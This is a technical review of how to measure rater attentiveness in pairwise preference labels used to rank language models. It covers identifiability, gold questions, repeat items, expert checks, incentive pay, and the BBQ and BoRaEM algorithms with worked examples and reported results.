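Tallies can be uninformative even when individual pairs are informative. Suppose attentive raters choose the first answer 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 10% of the time on the other half. Overall, they choose it 50% of the time, as coin tossers would, but two attentive raters who judge the same pair agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tossers. An analyst can use this agreement if several raters judge each pair. Chat users mostly judge answers to their own questions, so Cai and Li instead rely on the difference between the two models. Agreement would not determine the absolute level of attentiveness anyway, because it depends on η multiplied by each pair's distance from an even split.

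Attention is also hard to measure when μ is close to 50% but not equal to it. If the analyst knows μ, a rater who chooses A at rate r over n labels has an estimated η of (r − 1/2)/(μ − 1/2), with standard error

SE(η) = √(r(1 − r)/n) / (μ − 1/2)

The denominator magnifies the noise as μ approaches 50%. For a rater with η = 0.6, the formula gives:

| True preference rate (μ) | Rater's expected rate for A | Standard error of η from 100 labels | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
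|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 1.00 | about 10,000 |
| 60% | 56% | 0.50 | about 2,500 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.19 | about 360 |
| 98% | 79% | 0.09 | about 70 |

At μ = 55%, the standard error is as wide as the whole range of η, so 100 labels give almost no information about this rater.

Sorting raters into two groups takes fewer labels than measuring each rater's η, provided the groups differ enough. In the running example, an analyst who counts anyone with at least 13 choices of A as attentive would misclassify about 4 of the 30 coin tossers and 2 of the 70 attentive raters. If μ were 60% and the analyst moved the cutoff to 11, the errors would rise to about 12 coin tossers and 17 attentive raters.

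It is easy to choose systems with a large gap between them. Cai and Li used a reward model to compare answers from several language models on 20,000 prompts from each of three datasets. Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, beat the half-billion-parameter model in the same family 98% or 99% of the time. It beat a model based on Llama 3.1 with about 8 billion parameters 72% to 75% of the time. These results come from a reward model, and human readers might be less unanimous.

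### What can fix the scale

To find the absolute level of attentiveness, the analyst needs an anchor, meaning outside information for choosing one row from the table of possible explanations. The most direct anchor is a separate measurement of μ. Cai and Li assume in most of their analysis that μ is known, and suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate it from "a few tens of samples". An estimate from so few samples is imprecise. If 50 expert labels put μ at 80%, the standard error is about 6 points, and if μ were actually 86%, the average attentiveness in the running example would be 0.58 instead of 0.7. The experts must also share the tastes of the people whose preferences the evaluator wants to know. Liu and colleagues make a similar objection to checking individual annotators against experts.

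An evaluator who has measured μ for A and B no longer needs to correct the raw win rate for that comparison. The evaluator can instead use the measurement to work out how attentive the raters are, then apply that level to other comparisons the same raters judge, as long as they are equally attentive there.

Another way to fix the scale is to assume that some group is fully attentive. If the 70 better raters in the running example have η = 1, then μ is 80%. If they read only 90% of their pairs, μ is 83%. Both values fit the labels, so the assumption needs outside evidence, such as a report from a supervisor who watched these raters work. An analyst can also invent a perfect rater, as Bugakova and colleagues describe for Crowd-BT. When comparisons are sparse, the method adds a fictional, perfectly reliable worker who records one win and one loss for an imaginary item against every real item.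 The added comparisons stabilise the fit, but they contain no evidence about how attentive the real workers were.

The analyst can also put a prior, a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data, on μ or η. In Cai and Li's example of the user who chooses A 60% of the time, a prior that rules out μ above 0.7 rules out the explanation with μ = 1. Aczel and colleagues put a beta prior on each rater's η and a gamma prior on exp(s) for each item. A prior can be based on evidence, such as results from earlier comparisons of the same models, but often it is only a reasonable guess.

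Even unlimited labels would not completely remove the prior's influence on the estimate of μ, because the labels cannot distinguish between values of μ from 80% to 100%. Suppose an analyst has unlimited labels from the running example's two groups and treats every value of μ and of each group's η as equally likely beforehand. The posterior mean of μ is then about 88%, with a 95% interval from 80% to 99%. A second analyst, who expects the better group's η to be around 0.9 and gives it a Beta(9, 1) prior, gets a mean of about 84% from the same labels. Both means are above the true value of 80%.

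Assuming a shape for the distribution of η can also determine the scale. Cai and Li prove that their method recovers an unknown μ shared by all users if η follows a suitable continuous family, such as the beta distributions, and both the number of users and the number of labels per user grow without limit. The proof works because a wrong μ stretches or squeezes the distribution of η into a shape outside the assumed family. This does not help with the two groups in the running example, because a two-point distribution is still a two-point distribution after stretching.

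This result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Cai and Li's simulations include a Beta(3, 5) distribution, under which fewer than one user in 5,000 has an η above 0.9. In a realistic sample, hardly anyone would be attentive enough to show the true μ directly, so the estimate of μ would have to rely on that assumed shape. If the real distribution has a different shape, the estimate may be wrong even though the model fits the tallies well.

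Comparisons among many systems can also fix the scale if some of the quality gaps are large. Under the coin-flip model, a rater chooses a vastly better answer at most (1 + η)/2 of the time, so a rater who chooses such an answer 85% of the time has an η of about 0.7. With smaller gaps, the analyst can use the Bradley–Terry rule that the log odds of A over C equal the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C. In the earlier example with three systems, coin flips left the log odds of A over C 0.35 short of that sum. Correcting for the coin flips restores the rule only with η = 0.7.

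About 530 labels for each pair of systems would be enough to detect that discrepancy at two standard errors. If the true rates for A over B and for B over C were 60% instead of 80%, the discrepancy would shrink from 0.35 to 0.01, and the analyst would need about 370,000 labels per pair. These labels are evidence about η only if the Bradley–Terry rule holds for attentive raters. If real preferences break the rule, the violation will appear as carelessness in the fitted model, or the estimated carelessness will offset the violation and hide it.

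This method does not work for the temperature model. In that model, the labels depend only on β multiplied by the score difference, so doubling every score and halving every β changes nothing, however many systems the raters compare. Shejole and colleagues rescale the scores to a standard size after each round of fitting and adjust β to match. This convention lets the algorithm reach a single answer, but it provides no evidence that a rater with β = 1 is fully attentive. An analyst who can't tell which of the two models is right therefore needs an outside measurement to fix the scale, even with many systems.

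## Collecting labels so that attention can be measured

Evaluators can't separate attentiveness from taste using ordinary labels, so they have to plan the measurement before the raters start. An evaluator can ask an expert to re-label some of a rater's pairs, show the rater some pairs twice, mix in pairs whose better answer is already clear, or pair answers from systems of very different quality.

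Each design gives the rater a series of small tests. A random click passes a test half the time, whatever the design, and a careful judgement passes more often:

P(pass) = (1 + cη)/2

Liu and colleagues use this form for expert checks and repeat items, and it also fits the other two designs. The constant c measures how informative a test is. A fully attentive rater always passes when c = 1 but does no better than chance when c = 0, which makes the test worthless. Rearranging gives the estimate η = (2 × pass rate − 1)/c, so the evaluator needs a value for c, which is the anchor in each of these designs.

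Suppose a company wants to distinguish a rater with η = 1 from one with η = 0.8, and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. The number of tests it needs depends heavily on c:

| c | Pass rate if η = 1 | Pass rate if η = 0.8 | Tests needed per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 65% | 62% | about 2,800 |
| 0.36 | 68% | 64% | about 1,900 |
| 0.60 | 80% | 74% | about 530 |
| 0.90 | 95% | 86% | about 107 |
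| 0.96 | 98% | 88% | about 60 |

### Expert re-labelling

The company draws a random sample of a rater's labels, has an expert judge the same pairs, and counts how often the two agree. If attentive raters choose the first answer with probability p and the expert chooses it with probability pₑ, then for that pair

c = 4(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2)

If c̄ is the average of c over all pairs, the rater agrees with the expert with probability (1 + c̄η)/2. This average is high only when most pairs have a clear winner and the expert favours the same winner as the raters.

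c̄ is often low for preference labels. If p and pₑ are both 0.8 on every pair, c̄ is 0.36, and a perfectly attentive rater agrees with the expert 68% of the time. The company then needs about 1,900 expert judgements to distinguish this rater from one with η = 0.8, or about 2,800 if c̄ is 0.3.

Liu and colleagues also calculated a best case, in which the test can use the true preference rate of every pair. On three of four preference datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), the test still needed roughly 100 to 500 checked labels per rater to bring its errors down to a reasonable level. The fourth dataset, Skywork, needed far fewer because one answer is clearly better in most of its pairs. The preference rates came from reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, from GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback, and from human ratings of five qualities for HelpSteer. Human raters might find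 some of the apparently clear pairs less clear.

The range of 100 to 500 is a lower bound, and a practical test can need many more checks. For pairs with p = 0.8, the formula behind the bound gives a minimum of about 150 checks for the two error rates to total 10%. A checker who knows the majority's choice on every pair and counts how often the rater agrees with it has c = 0.6 and needs about 530 checks. An expert whose tastes vary as much as the raters' tastes do needs the 1,900 given above.

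Even at the lower bound, assessing an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week would mean re-labelling a few hundred of them every week. Liu and colleagues consider this infeasible, and point out that a company with that many expert hours could have the experts do the annotation. If it did, someone would still have to check the experts' labels.

The company also has to estimate c̄, which it can do by having two experts label the same pairs independently. If they agree 68% of the time, and their tastes match those of attentive raters, c̄ is 0.36. But if the experts favour the first answer 80% of the time and attentive raters favour it only 70% of the time, the true c̄ is 0.24, and a fully attentive rater agrees with an expert 62% of the time. A company that assumes 0.36 will then estimate that rater's η as 0.67 instead of 1.

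Expert checks work best on pairs where careful people rarely disagree, such as two answers to a question about drug doses when one is wrong. On such pairs, c̄ may approach 1, and a hundred checks or fewer can be enough.

### Repeat items

A repeat item replaces the expert with the rater. The company picks some pairs at random, shows them again later in the job, and counts how often the rater makes the same choice. Because each rater is compared only with themselves, an unusual taste does no harm. Liu and colleagues give the probability of self-agreement as

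P(same choice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here δ (delta) is the probability that an attentive rater, despite judging the pair properly, chooses at random the second time. Half of those random choices match the first choice, so an attentive rater contradicts themselves with probability δ/2. In the general formula, c = 1 − δ.

If δ = 0.1, a fully attentive rater repeats the earlier choice 95% of the time and a rater with η = 0.8 does so 86% of the time. The company needs about 107 repeat items to distinguish them, or about 2,800 expert checks at c̄ = 0.3. Liu and colleagues simulated a similar comparison, with 10,000 trials per setting. Over a wide range of sample sizes, repeat items led to fewer errors than even the theoretical best case for expert checks. The advantage was greatest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most pairs are close.

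The result depends on δ being small, which Liu and colleagues assume but don't measure. They set δ to 0.02 in their main calculations on pay and try values up to 0.2 elsewhere. The 70 attentive raters in the running example choose A 80% of the time. This could be because each has a firm opinion on every pair, in which case δ = 0. It could also be because each is 80% likely to choose A on every pair and decides afresh each time. They would then repeat their choices only 68% of the time, δ would be 0.64, and the company would need about 1,900 repeat items, the same number as with an expert at c̄ = 0.36. Liu and colleagues also treat δ as unrelated to how close the pairs are, which is doubtful because raters probably waver more on close pairs than on clear ones.

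A wrong δ also shifts the estimate. If the company assumes 0.1 and the true value is 0.3, a fully attentive rater repeats 85% of choices and gets an estimated η of 0.78. The company can estimate δ by giving repeat items of the same kind to people it has watched working carefully.

#### One state of attention or two

The self-agreement formula contains another assumption. It gives each repeated pair a single state of attention that covers both showings, so the rater either judges the pair both times or clicks at random both times. That could be right if attention depends on the pair, for example because a rater always skips long answers. The coin-flip model, however, normally draws attention separately for each label. A rater then judges both showings with probability η², and if either click is random the two choices match half the time:

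P(same choice) = 1/2 + η²(1 − δ)/2

Suppose a rater repeats 80% of choices and δ = 0.1. If the rater's attention is the same both times they see a pair, η is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. If attention is drawn independently each time, η² is about 0.67, so η is about 0.82. If all raters were like this one, a raw win rate of 71% would become about 82% after correction with the first value of η, and about 76% with the second.

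Gold questions can help determine which version is right, which is hard to do with repeat items alone. If attentive readers always get the gold questions right, a rater with η = 0.67 answers 83% of them correctly and one with η = 0.82 answers 91% correctly. Pooling answers from many raters would show which figure is closer.

Pooling raters can lead to overestimates of their average attentiveness, though. When attention is drawn afresh each time, the raters' combined self-agreement gives the average of η², not the square of the average η. In the running example, every η is 0 or 1, so η² equals η and both average 0.7. Taking the square root of the pooled figure gives 0.84, which is much too high.

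#### Memory and habits

Raters may also remember what they clicked. If a rater who chooses at random recalls 30% of their first choices and repeats them to look consistent, self-agreement rises from 50% to 65%, and the estimate of η (with one state of attention and δ = 0.1) rises from 0 to 0.33. A longer gap between the two showings makes recall less likely, but it also gives a careful rater more time to change their mind. A job of only 20 pairs leaves little room for a gap.

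A rater who always clicks left will repeat every choice if the answers keep their positions, and so will appear perfectly attentive. If the answers switch sides on the second showing, this rater will choose the other answer every time. The evaluator should swap sides on a random half of the repeats. The left-clicker's overall self-agreement then falls to 50%, the same as a coin tosser's, but the gap in self-agreement between unswapped and swapped repeats reveals the left-clicking.

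Swapping sides doesn't catch a rater who always picks the longer answer, because that rater chooses the same answer in either order without reading. Only a test that checks choices against an outside standard can reveal the inattention.

### Gold questions

A gold question is a pair whose better answer the evaluator knows in advance. Suppose a rater is attentive with probability η and otherwise guesses at random. If attentive raters choose the better answer with probability g, the rater passes with probability 1/2 + η(g − 1/2), so c = 2g − 1. Distinguishing η = 1 from η = 0.8 takes about 60 gold questions per rater when g is 98%, and about 200 when g is 90%.

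In their golden-questions paper of May 2025, Liu and colleagues give two rules for choosing the questions. Each question should have as certain an answer as possible, so that a failure reflects carelessness rather than taste. It should also look like the rest of the job, since raters who can spot the tests may read only those. They recommend a few tens of questions, up to about a hundred, and warn that raters can attack a small set more easily.

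Writing that many questions by hand is slow, so the paper uses a reward model to select them. The model estimates the probability that people prefer the first answer in every unlabelled pair. The company keeps the pairs whose probability is furthest from 50%, and experts can then remove any doubtful ones. To test the idea, Liu and colleagues compared a reward model's choices with the recorded preferences in six datasets. In most of them, the model matched the record more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. This doesn't establish a g of 98%, and the mismatches could be either model errors or careless labels in the record.

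The paper then reports an experiment in which 90 people on Prolific each chose the safer answer in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the nine pairs were tests. For 45 people, these were gold questions selected using the reward model. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence that said the question was an attention check and which response to select. Anyone who passed both tests received a bonus worth half the base payment. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could score everyone's accuracy on them.

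| Type of test | Accuracy of those who passed both | Accuracy of those who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that real gold questions are better at identifying careful annotators. A difference in this direction makes sense, because a person can obey a visible instruction without reading the answers. But the experiment is small, and even if each set of 45 had split evenly into passes and failures, the 4-point difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of about 5 points. The people who failed were also not answering purely at random. If careful readers always get the other seven pairs right, an accuracy of 81% corresponds to an η of about 0.62.

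Two tests are also far too few to judge an individual rater. A coin tosser passes both a quarter of the time, so 7 or 8 of the 30 coin tossers in the running example would pass.

Gold questions also tend to be easy, because the pairs with the most certain answers are the easiest. A rater who skims may get them all right and still miss subtler differences in other pairs. In the temperature model, a rater with β = 0.6 resembles someone with η = 0.6 on close pairs, but would look like someone with η = 0.95 on gold questions with a score difference of 6. Mixing very easy and moderately easy gold questions would show whether accuracy falls as the questions get harder, though the evaluator would need a separate g for each level of difficulty.

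The gold set may also inherit the reward model's biases. If the model favours long answers, the longer answer will count as right in many gold pairs, and a rater who always picks the longer one will pass. The experts who screen the set can prevent this by keeping some pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better.

### Pairs from two unequal systems

A chat service can't add gold questions to its users' conversations. Cai and Li point out that it also can't make users repeat a judgement or have experts check every prompt. But it controls which models write the two answers, and Cai and Li suggest using a stronger model and a weaker one. Users who read the answers will mostly pick the stronger model's answer, while users who click at random will pick it half the time.

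The probability of choosing the stronger model is 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2), so c = 2μ − 1. A gold question needs one answer that nearly everyone prefers, but with this method the platform only needs to know μ, how often attentive users prefer the stronger model on average. Distinguishing η = 1 from η = 0.8 takes about 530 labels at μ = 80% and about 60 at μ = 98%.

The stronger model needn't win as often as 98% of the time. According to the reward model that Cai and Li used, Qwen2.5-7B beats Llama-3.2-1B on 90% to 93% of prompts, and Llama-3.2-1B beats Qwen2.5-0.5B on about 80%. Each pair's win rate differed little across three sets of prompts, so a platform might be able to measure μ once and use it for some time.

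Overestimating μ makes raters look less attentive than they are. Suppose the reward model puts μ at 98%, but attentive people choose the stronger model only 90% of the time. A fully attentive user then gets an η of 0.83. If the raters in the running example took this test, their average attentiveness would come out at 0.58 instead of 0.7, and the corrected win rate for A would be 86% instead of 80%. It is therefore worth having people, not just a reward model, measure μ for the pair of systems in the test.

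Cai and Li also simulated how much data the method needs to recover the distribution of attentiveness across users. They set μ to 0.8 and gave the algorithm that value. With 200 users and 50 labels each, the largest relative error in any estimated parameter was 12% when the users fell into two groups and 20% when their attentiveness followed a beta distribution. With 800 users and 200 labels each, which is more labels than many real users will ever give, this error was 0.5% or less in both cases.

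The main drawback is that users regularly receive a poor answer next to a good one. Very unequal pairs can also be less useful for DPO training. And, as with easy gold questions, a rater may need only a glance to see a huge gap in quality.

An evaluator who hires raters to compare two similar systems, A and B, can use the same idea by adding a few pairs that compare A's output with that of a much weaker third system. The evaluator can then measure attention from the raters' choices on the added pairs, without changing the A–B pairs.

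### Testing one rater or the whole group

The sample sizes above are for judging individual raters, which a company must do before it dismisses someone or withholds pay. Correcting a win rate requires only the group's average attentiveness, which takes much less data to measure.

Suppose each of the 100 raters in the running example takes five extra tests, 500 in all. With gold questions or unequal pairs at 98%, the estimate of average attentiveness, 0.7, has a standard error of about 0.03. Repeat items with δ = 0.1 do almost as well. With expert checks at c̄ = 0.36, the standard error is about 0.12, and the evaluator has to pay for 500 expert judgements, which might be better used to measure the true preference rate directly. For a single coin tosser, five of the best tests leave a standard error of nearly 0.5, so a rater's pay shouldn't depend on them. All of these calculations take c as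 known exactly.

### Response times

Platforms can easily record how long each label took, even when the labels come from chat users. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs more than two minutes to read two answers of 300 words each. A rater who clicks after eight seconds can't have read both.

A fast click can still give a good label when the pair is easy, such as when one answer is obviously in the wrong language or refuses a harmless request. In Xing's experiment with rotated bars, people also answered faster when the difference was large. A single time cutoff would therefore penalise good raters on easy pairs. A slow response is even less informative, because the rater may have left the page open while doing something else.

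Response times are more useful when combined with another test. Suppose raters pass 55% of gold questions when they answer within ten seconds and 95% when they take longer, and attentive readers pass 98%. The fast labels then have an average η of about 0.1 and the slow ones about 0.94. The evaluator can assign each group its own η, provided that fast clicks on gold questions resemble fast clicks elsewhere. However, raters who learn that fast answers count against them can wait before clicking.

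### Paying for attention

Both papers by Liu and colleagues also study how a company should use these tests to set pay. They assume that annotators choose their level of effort, dislike uncertain income, and know the contract in advance. In the paper on hired annotators, a company that pays a fixed bonus for passing a threshold loses value relative to one that could observe effort directly, and with n tests the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). If pay instead rises steadily with the share of tests passed, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no contract can improve on that rate. Four times as many tests therefore cut the loss to a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little under half with a threshold bonus. The threshold bonus does worse because annotators reduce their effort until they expect to pass only narrowly, so even good ones sometimes miss the bonus by bad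 luck. The golden-questions paper extends the result for threshold bonuses to a wider class of tests. It also attributes the faster rate to proportional pay, but notes that a threshold gives the company clearer control over the effort annotators choose. These are mathematical results about idealised workers. The Prolific experiment offered everyone the same bonus, so it doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

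### Raters who let a language model answer

All four designs assume that a rater who isn't reading will choose more or less at random. But a rater can paste the prompt and both answers into a chatbot and click whatever it recommends. This rater pays no attention to the answers, but their labels aren't random, so their η can still be high.

The experiments above show that software can do well on such tests. In the golden-questions paper, reward models closely matched recorded human preferences on the pairs they were most confident about, which are the pairs the method turns into gold questions. Even a model with about 3 billion parameters did this. Cai and Li's simulations used a reward model in place of attentive users, so their method would give a real user who relied on that model an η near 1.

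Repeat items don't help detect a rater who uses a reward model to choose, because the model gives the same answer the same score each time. A chatbot's choices may vary a little, but probably not on clear pairs. A chatbot can also pass instructed checks, because it can read the instruction along with the rest of the text.

An expert check can make a chatbot look better than an attentive human. Suppose p and pₑ are 0.8 on every pair, and the chatbot always picks the answer that most people prefer. It agrees with the expert 80% of the time, while an attentive human agrees 68% of the time. The formula gives an η of 1.67, which is impossible for a human rater in the coin-flip model. An estimate well above 1 is therefore a warning sign, but the evaluator will miss it if the software caps estimates at 1.

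These raters can bias the win rate in either direction. If the 30 coin tossers in the running example all used this chatbot, they would choose A every time and the raw rate would be 86%. If the chatbot instead favoured B's style and chose A on only 30% of pairs, the raw rate would be 65%. In both cases nearly all the raters could pass the attention tests, and the evaluator would then make no correction.

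Unusually high agreement between raters may be a sign that they are using the same chatbot, since two people who do so almost always agree and attentive people often don't. An evaluator with several labels per pair can look for groups of raters who agree far more than a supervised group does on the same pairs. This comparison would also flag people with very similar tastes, so a high level of agreement can justify a closer look at how someone works but not a refusal to pay them.

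## Estimating attention while ranking many systems

An evaluator who ranks many systems at once can often estimate attentiveness without adding test questions. Some pairs will match a strong system against a weak one, and a rater who reads the responses will mostly pick the strong one. These pairs act as gold questions, but the evaluator doesn't need to know the better answers in advance, because they can tell which systems are strong from all the raters' labels together.

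The raters don't have to judge the same pairs. In one dataset from Aczel and colleagues, 62 people made 2,062 comparisons among 28 systems. The 378 possible pairs average only five or six labels each, too few for a reliable majority. But each system appears in about 147 comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model can give it a reasonable score. The scores predict how often attentive raters would choose each system in any pair, and the analyst can check each rater's choices against those predictions.

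Careless raters also influence the scores, so the analyst has to estimate scores and attentiveness together. Checking raters against shared scores makes the majority's taste the standard, so a careful rater with unusual taste can appear inattentive.

### One round of BBQ

BBQ, the coin-flip version of the Bradley–Terry model, does this with expectation–maximisation. Each round begins with a weight, γ (gamma), for every label. This is the probability that the label was a real judgement and not a random click, given the current estimates:

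γ = ηp / (ηp + (1 − η)/2)

Here p is the probability that an attentive rater would have made the same choice. Take the earlier example of three systems, in which attentive raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80% of the time and A to C 94% of the time. In the λ notation, where λ = exp(s), these rates correspond to scores of 16, 4 and 1. For a rater with a current η of 0.7, the weights are:

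| Rater's choice | Probability for an attentive rater (p) | γ |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 94% | 0.81 |
| A over B | 80% | 0.79 |
| One of two equally good systems over the other | 50% | 0.70 |
| B over A | 20% | 0.48 |
| C over A | 6% | 0.22 |

Choosing the favourite raises γ only slightly, because a rater choosing at random would also pick the favourite half the time. Choosing a clear underdog lowers γ a lot. A choice between two equal systems leaves γ at 0.7, so it provides no information about attention.

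BBQ then re-estimates each rater's η from the weights of that rater's n labels. With the prior that Aczel and colleagues use, a Beta(10, 2) distribution, the update is

new η = (sum of γ + 9) / (n + 10)

Suppose a rater judges each of the three match-ups ten times, and picks A over B eight times, B over C eight times and A over C nine times. The weights sum to 22.1, and η rises from 0.70 to 0.78. For a rater who guesses at random and splits every match-up five to five, the weights sum to 17.9, and η falls to 0.67.

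The last update gives every system a new score:

new λᵢ = (sum of γ over i's wins + 4) / (sum over opponents j of Gᵢⱼ/(λᵢ + λⱼ) + 0.1)

Gᵢⱼ is the sum of γ over all labels that compare i with j, and the 4 and the 0.1 come from the prior on the scores. Suppose the 100 raters in the running example all judge each match-up ten times. A beats B in 710 labels and C in 809, which makes 1,519 wins. With every η at 0.7, the weights reduce these to 560 + 659 = 1,219, the number of wins A received from the 70 attentive raters. Both G values are 700, so without the prior, the bottom of the fraction is 700/20 + 700/17, or about 76.2. The new score is 1,219/76.2 = 16, the same as the old one. The weights therefore remove the coin tossers' effect on average, even before the algorithm has identified them. Later rounds separate the coin tossers from the attentive raters, which reduces the noise.

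The prior has a large effect on η because it is equivalent to ten extra labels per rater, nine of them real judgements. If the scores stay at 16, 4 and 1 and the rounds continue, the attentive rater's η settles at about 0.91 and the coin tosser's at about 0.62. Without the prior, they would settle at 0.93 and 0. With the prior, the η of a coin tosser who always splits evenly would fall to 0.3 only after about 180 labels. BBQ's η is therefore useful for weighting raters, but a value of 0.62 after 30 labels is no evidence that someone read most of the pairs.

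Each round raises the posterior probability of the estimates or leaves it unchanged. The algorithm converges to a stationary point, which might be a local peak rather than the best solution overall.

### How well BBQ finds the best system

Aczel and colleagues compared BBQ with Crowd-BT and with a Bayesian version of the plain Bradley–Terry model, which has the same prior on scores but treats all raters alike. They drew 10,000 bootstrap samples of raters from each dataset (1,000 from HUMAINE, the largest), choosing raters at random with replacement, so some appear several times in a sample and others not at all. They fitted the models to each sample and counted how often the top-ranked system matched the one in a reference ranking.

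| Dataset | Raters | Labels per rater | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHQ, unscreened raters | 62 | 33 | 24% | 32% | 61% |
| IHQ, screened raters | 50 | 40 | 99% | 97% | 99.9% |
| IHQ, all raters | 112 | 36 | 75% | 85% | 99% |
| ConHa (images) | 40 | 38 | 57% | 67% | 77% |
| HUMAINE (language models) | 1,977 | 53 | 97% | 83% | 98.5% |
| MT-Bench (language models) | 65 | 52 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

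In IHQ, raters saw two compressed versions of an image and chose the one that looked more like the original. The screened raters had passed checks of colour vision, contrast sensitivity and display quality, and had completed practice comparisons. BBQ's advantage is largest among the unscreened raters. On two other image datasets, WD and HiFiC, every method scored at least 98.6%. WD had only five raters, and Aczel and colleagues believe they were researchers from the study that collected the data.

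The methods hardly differ in how well they rank all the systems. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match, was 0.843 for BBQ on the unscreened raters and 0.837 for plain Bradley–Terry. With 28 systems, this means BBQ put about one more pair out of 378 in the right order. Its advantage here is mostly in choosing the winner among the leading systems.

Screening the raters worked nearly as well as modelling them. Plain Bradley–Terry, fitted to the 2,012 labels from screened raters, found the top system 99% of the time; BBQ needed all 4,074 labels to do about the same. Because the screening tested raters' eyesight and screens, a low η among the other raters might reflect a poor monitor rather than inattention.

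Some of the reference rankings were more independent than others. For IHQ, the reference was the official leaderboard of a 2024 image-compression contest, and for HUMAINE it was the public leaderboard. For the other datasets, Aczel and colleagues used the ranking from the full dataset, so the test measures whether a method gives a stable answer, not whether the answer is right. All three methods agreed on the top system in the full data, so this choice of reference didn't favour BBQ in identifying the top system. The paper discloses that two of its three authors, Till Aczel and Lucas Theis, worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells rankings and rater-quality evaluation of this kind, and that Mabyduck paid for the IHQ study.

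#### Why Crowd-BT did worse

Crowd-BT's formula is equivalent to BBQ's, so something else must explain the gap between 32% and 61%. One likely cause is that Crowd-BT allows negative η, so it can reverse the votes of a rater who disagreed with the scores by chance. Aczel and colleagues also attribute the gap to the small number of labels per rater. They ran Google Research's Crowd-BT software, which they describe as a simplified version of the method, with its default settings. The results may therefore understate how well a well-tuned Crowd-BT could perform.

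Crowd-BT was also slow, taking about 15 minutes per bootstrap sample on HUMAINE, while BBQ took seconds. Earlier, *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) introduced a faster method that chooses which pair to ask about next. On a video-quality dataset, 100 runs of this method took 18 seconds, compared with about 10 minutes for Crowd-BT, and the method consistently improved Kendall's tau by roughly 5%.

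#### How much depends on the priors

Aczel and colleagues also changed the priors and repeated the test on all the IHQ raters. With a Beta(200, 2) prior, which forces every η close to 1, BBQ's success rate fell from 99% to 80%, close to that of plain Bradley–Terry. This suggests that the gain comes from treating raters differently.

But a different prior on the scores gave plain Bradley–Terry almost the same gain. The usual prior gives the systems' scores s a standard deviation of about 0.47. With a tighter prior, equivalent to about 0.1, plain Bradley–Terry found the top system in at least 99.5% of samples, though its Kendall's tau fell slightly, from 0.924 to about 0.905. On ConHa, the tighter prior raised plain Bradley–Terry from about 56% to 72%, still below BBQ's 77%. Evaluators testing whether rater modelling helps should therefore compare it with a plain model that has a well-chosen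 prior.

### BoRaEM and the temperature model

Shejole and colleagues developed an algorithm called BoRaEM for the temperature model, in which a rater with sensitivity β picks one item over another with probability σ(βd), where d is the first item's score minus the second's. No simple formula gives the β that makes a set of labels most likely, because each label contributes a logistic function to the likelihood. Earlier methods, including the one in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, estimate β by taking small gradient steps.

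BoRaEM replaces each curve with something easier to maximise. It attaches a hidden number, ω, to every label and gives ω a Pólya–Gamma distribution, which has a convenient property: averaging over ω reproduces the logistic curve exactly, but for any fixed ω the log-likelihood is a parabola in βd. A sum of parabolas has a peak that a short formula can locate. Since ω is unknown, each round uses its expected value, κ (kappa):

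κ = tanh(x/2) / (2x), with x equal to the current βd

This is 1/4 when x = 0 and shrinks as x moves away from zero. If the scores are fixed, the best β for a rater is then

β = (sum of d) / (2 × sum of κd²)

Suppose a rater picks A over B in 16 of 20 labels and the scores differ by 1.39, so the values of d sum to 12 × 1.39 = 16.6. BoRaEM starts every rater at β = 0.8, which gives κ = 0.227, and the formula raises β to 0.95. For a rater who guesses at random and splits 10 to 10, the values of d cancel and β drops to 0 in one step.

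The software also puts a prior on β that pulls it towards 0, which lowers the 0.95 to 0.85. BBQ's prior instead pulls η towards 0.9. A rater who has given only a few labels therefore tends to have less influence in BoRaEM than in BBQ.

With β fixed, the algorithm finds the scores by solving a set of linear equations in which each label has weight β²κ. It alternates between updating β and the scores until both converge, then recalculates κ and repeats.

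#### What the guarantee covers

Shejole and colleagues prove that any local optimum in one round's maximisation is close to the best solution for that round. The bound on the distance depends on how well a single set of scores and sensitivities can fit the round's targets. As with BBQ, the likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the algorithm as a whole might still stop at a local maximum of the likelihood.

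The proof requires strict conditions. All scores must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the best item beats the worst at most 55% of the time. Workers and pairs must be sampled uniformly at random, and the number of labels must be at least some multiple of the number of workers times the number of items. One of the paper's datasets has only 250,249 labels for 4,091 workers and 9,150 items, whose product is about 37 million.

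The proof also assumes that no worker's comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. Without loops, each worker can make at most one fewer comparison than there are items, so the total number of labels is smaller than the number of workers times the number of items. But the constant in the proof requires several times that product. These conditions appear to conflict, so the case for BoRaEM rests on its test results.

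### Faces, reading passages and artificial spammers

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two datasets with known answers. In FaceAge, workers chose the older of two people in photographs. In the Passage data, which Chen and colleagues collected for Crowd-BT, workers chose the harder of two texts. Accuracy is the percentage of item pairs that the final scores order correctly.

| Method | FaceAge accuracy | Passage accuracy | FaceAge running time |
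|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 seconds |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 seconds |
| Temperature model, gradient steps | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 seconds |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% | 6.6 seconds |

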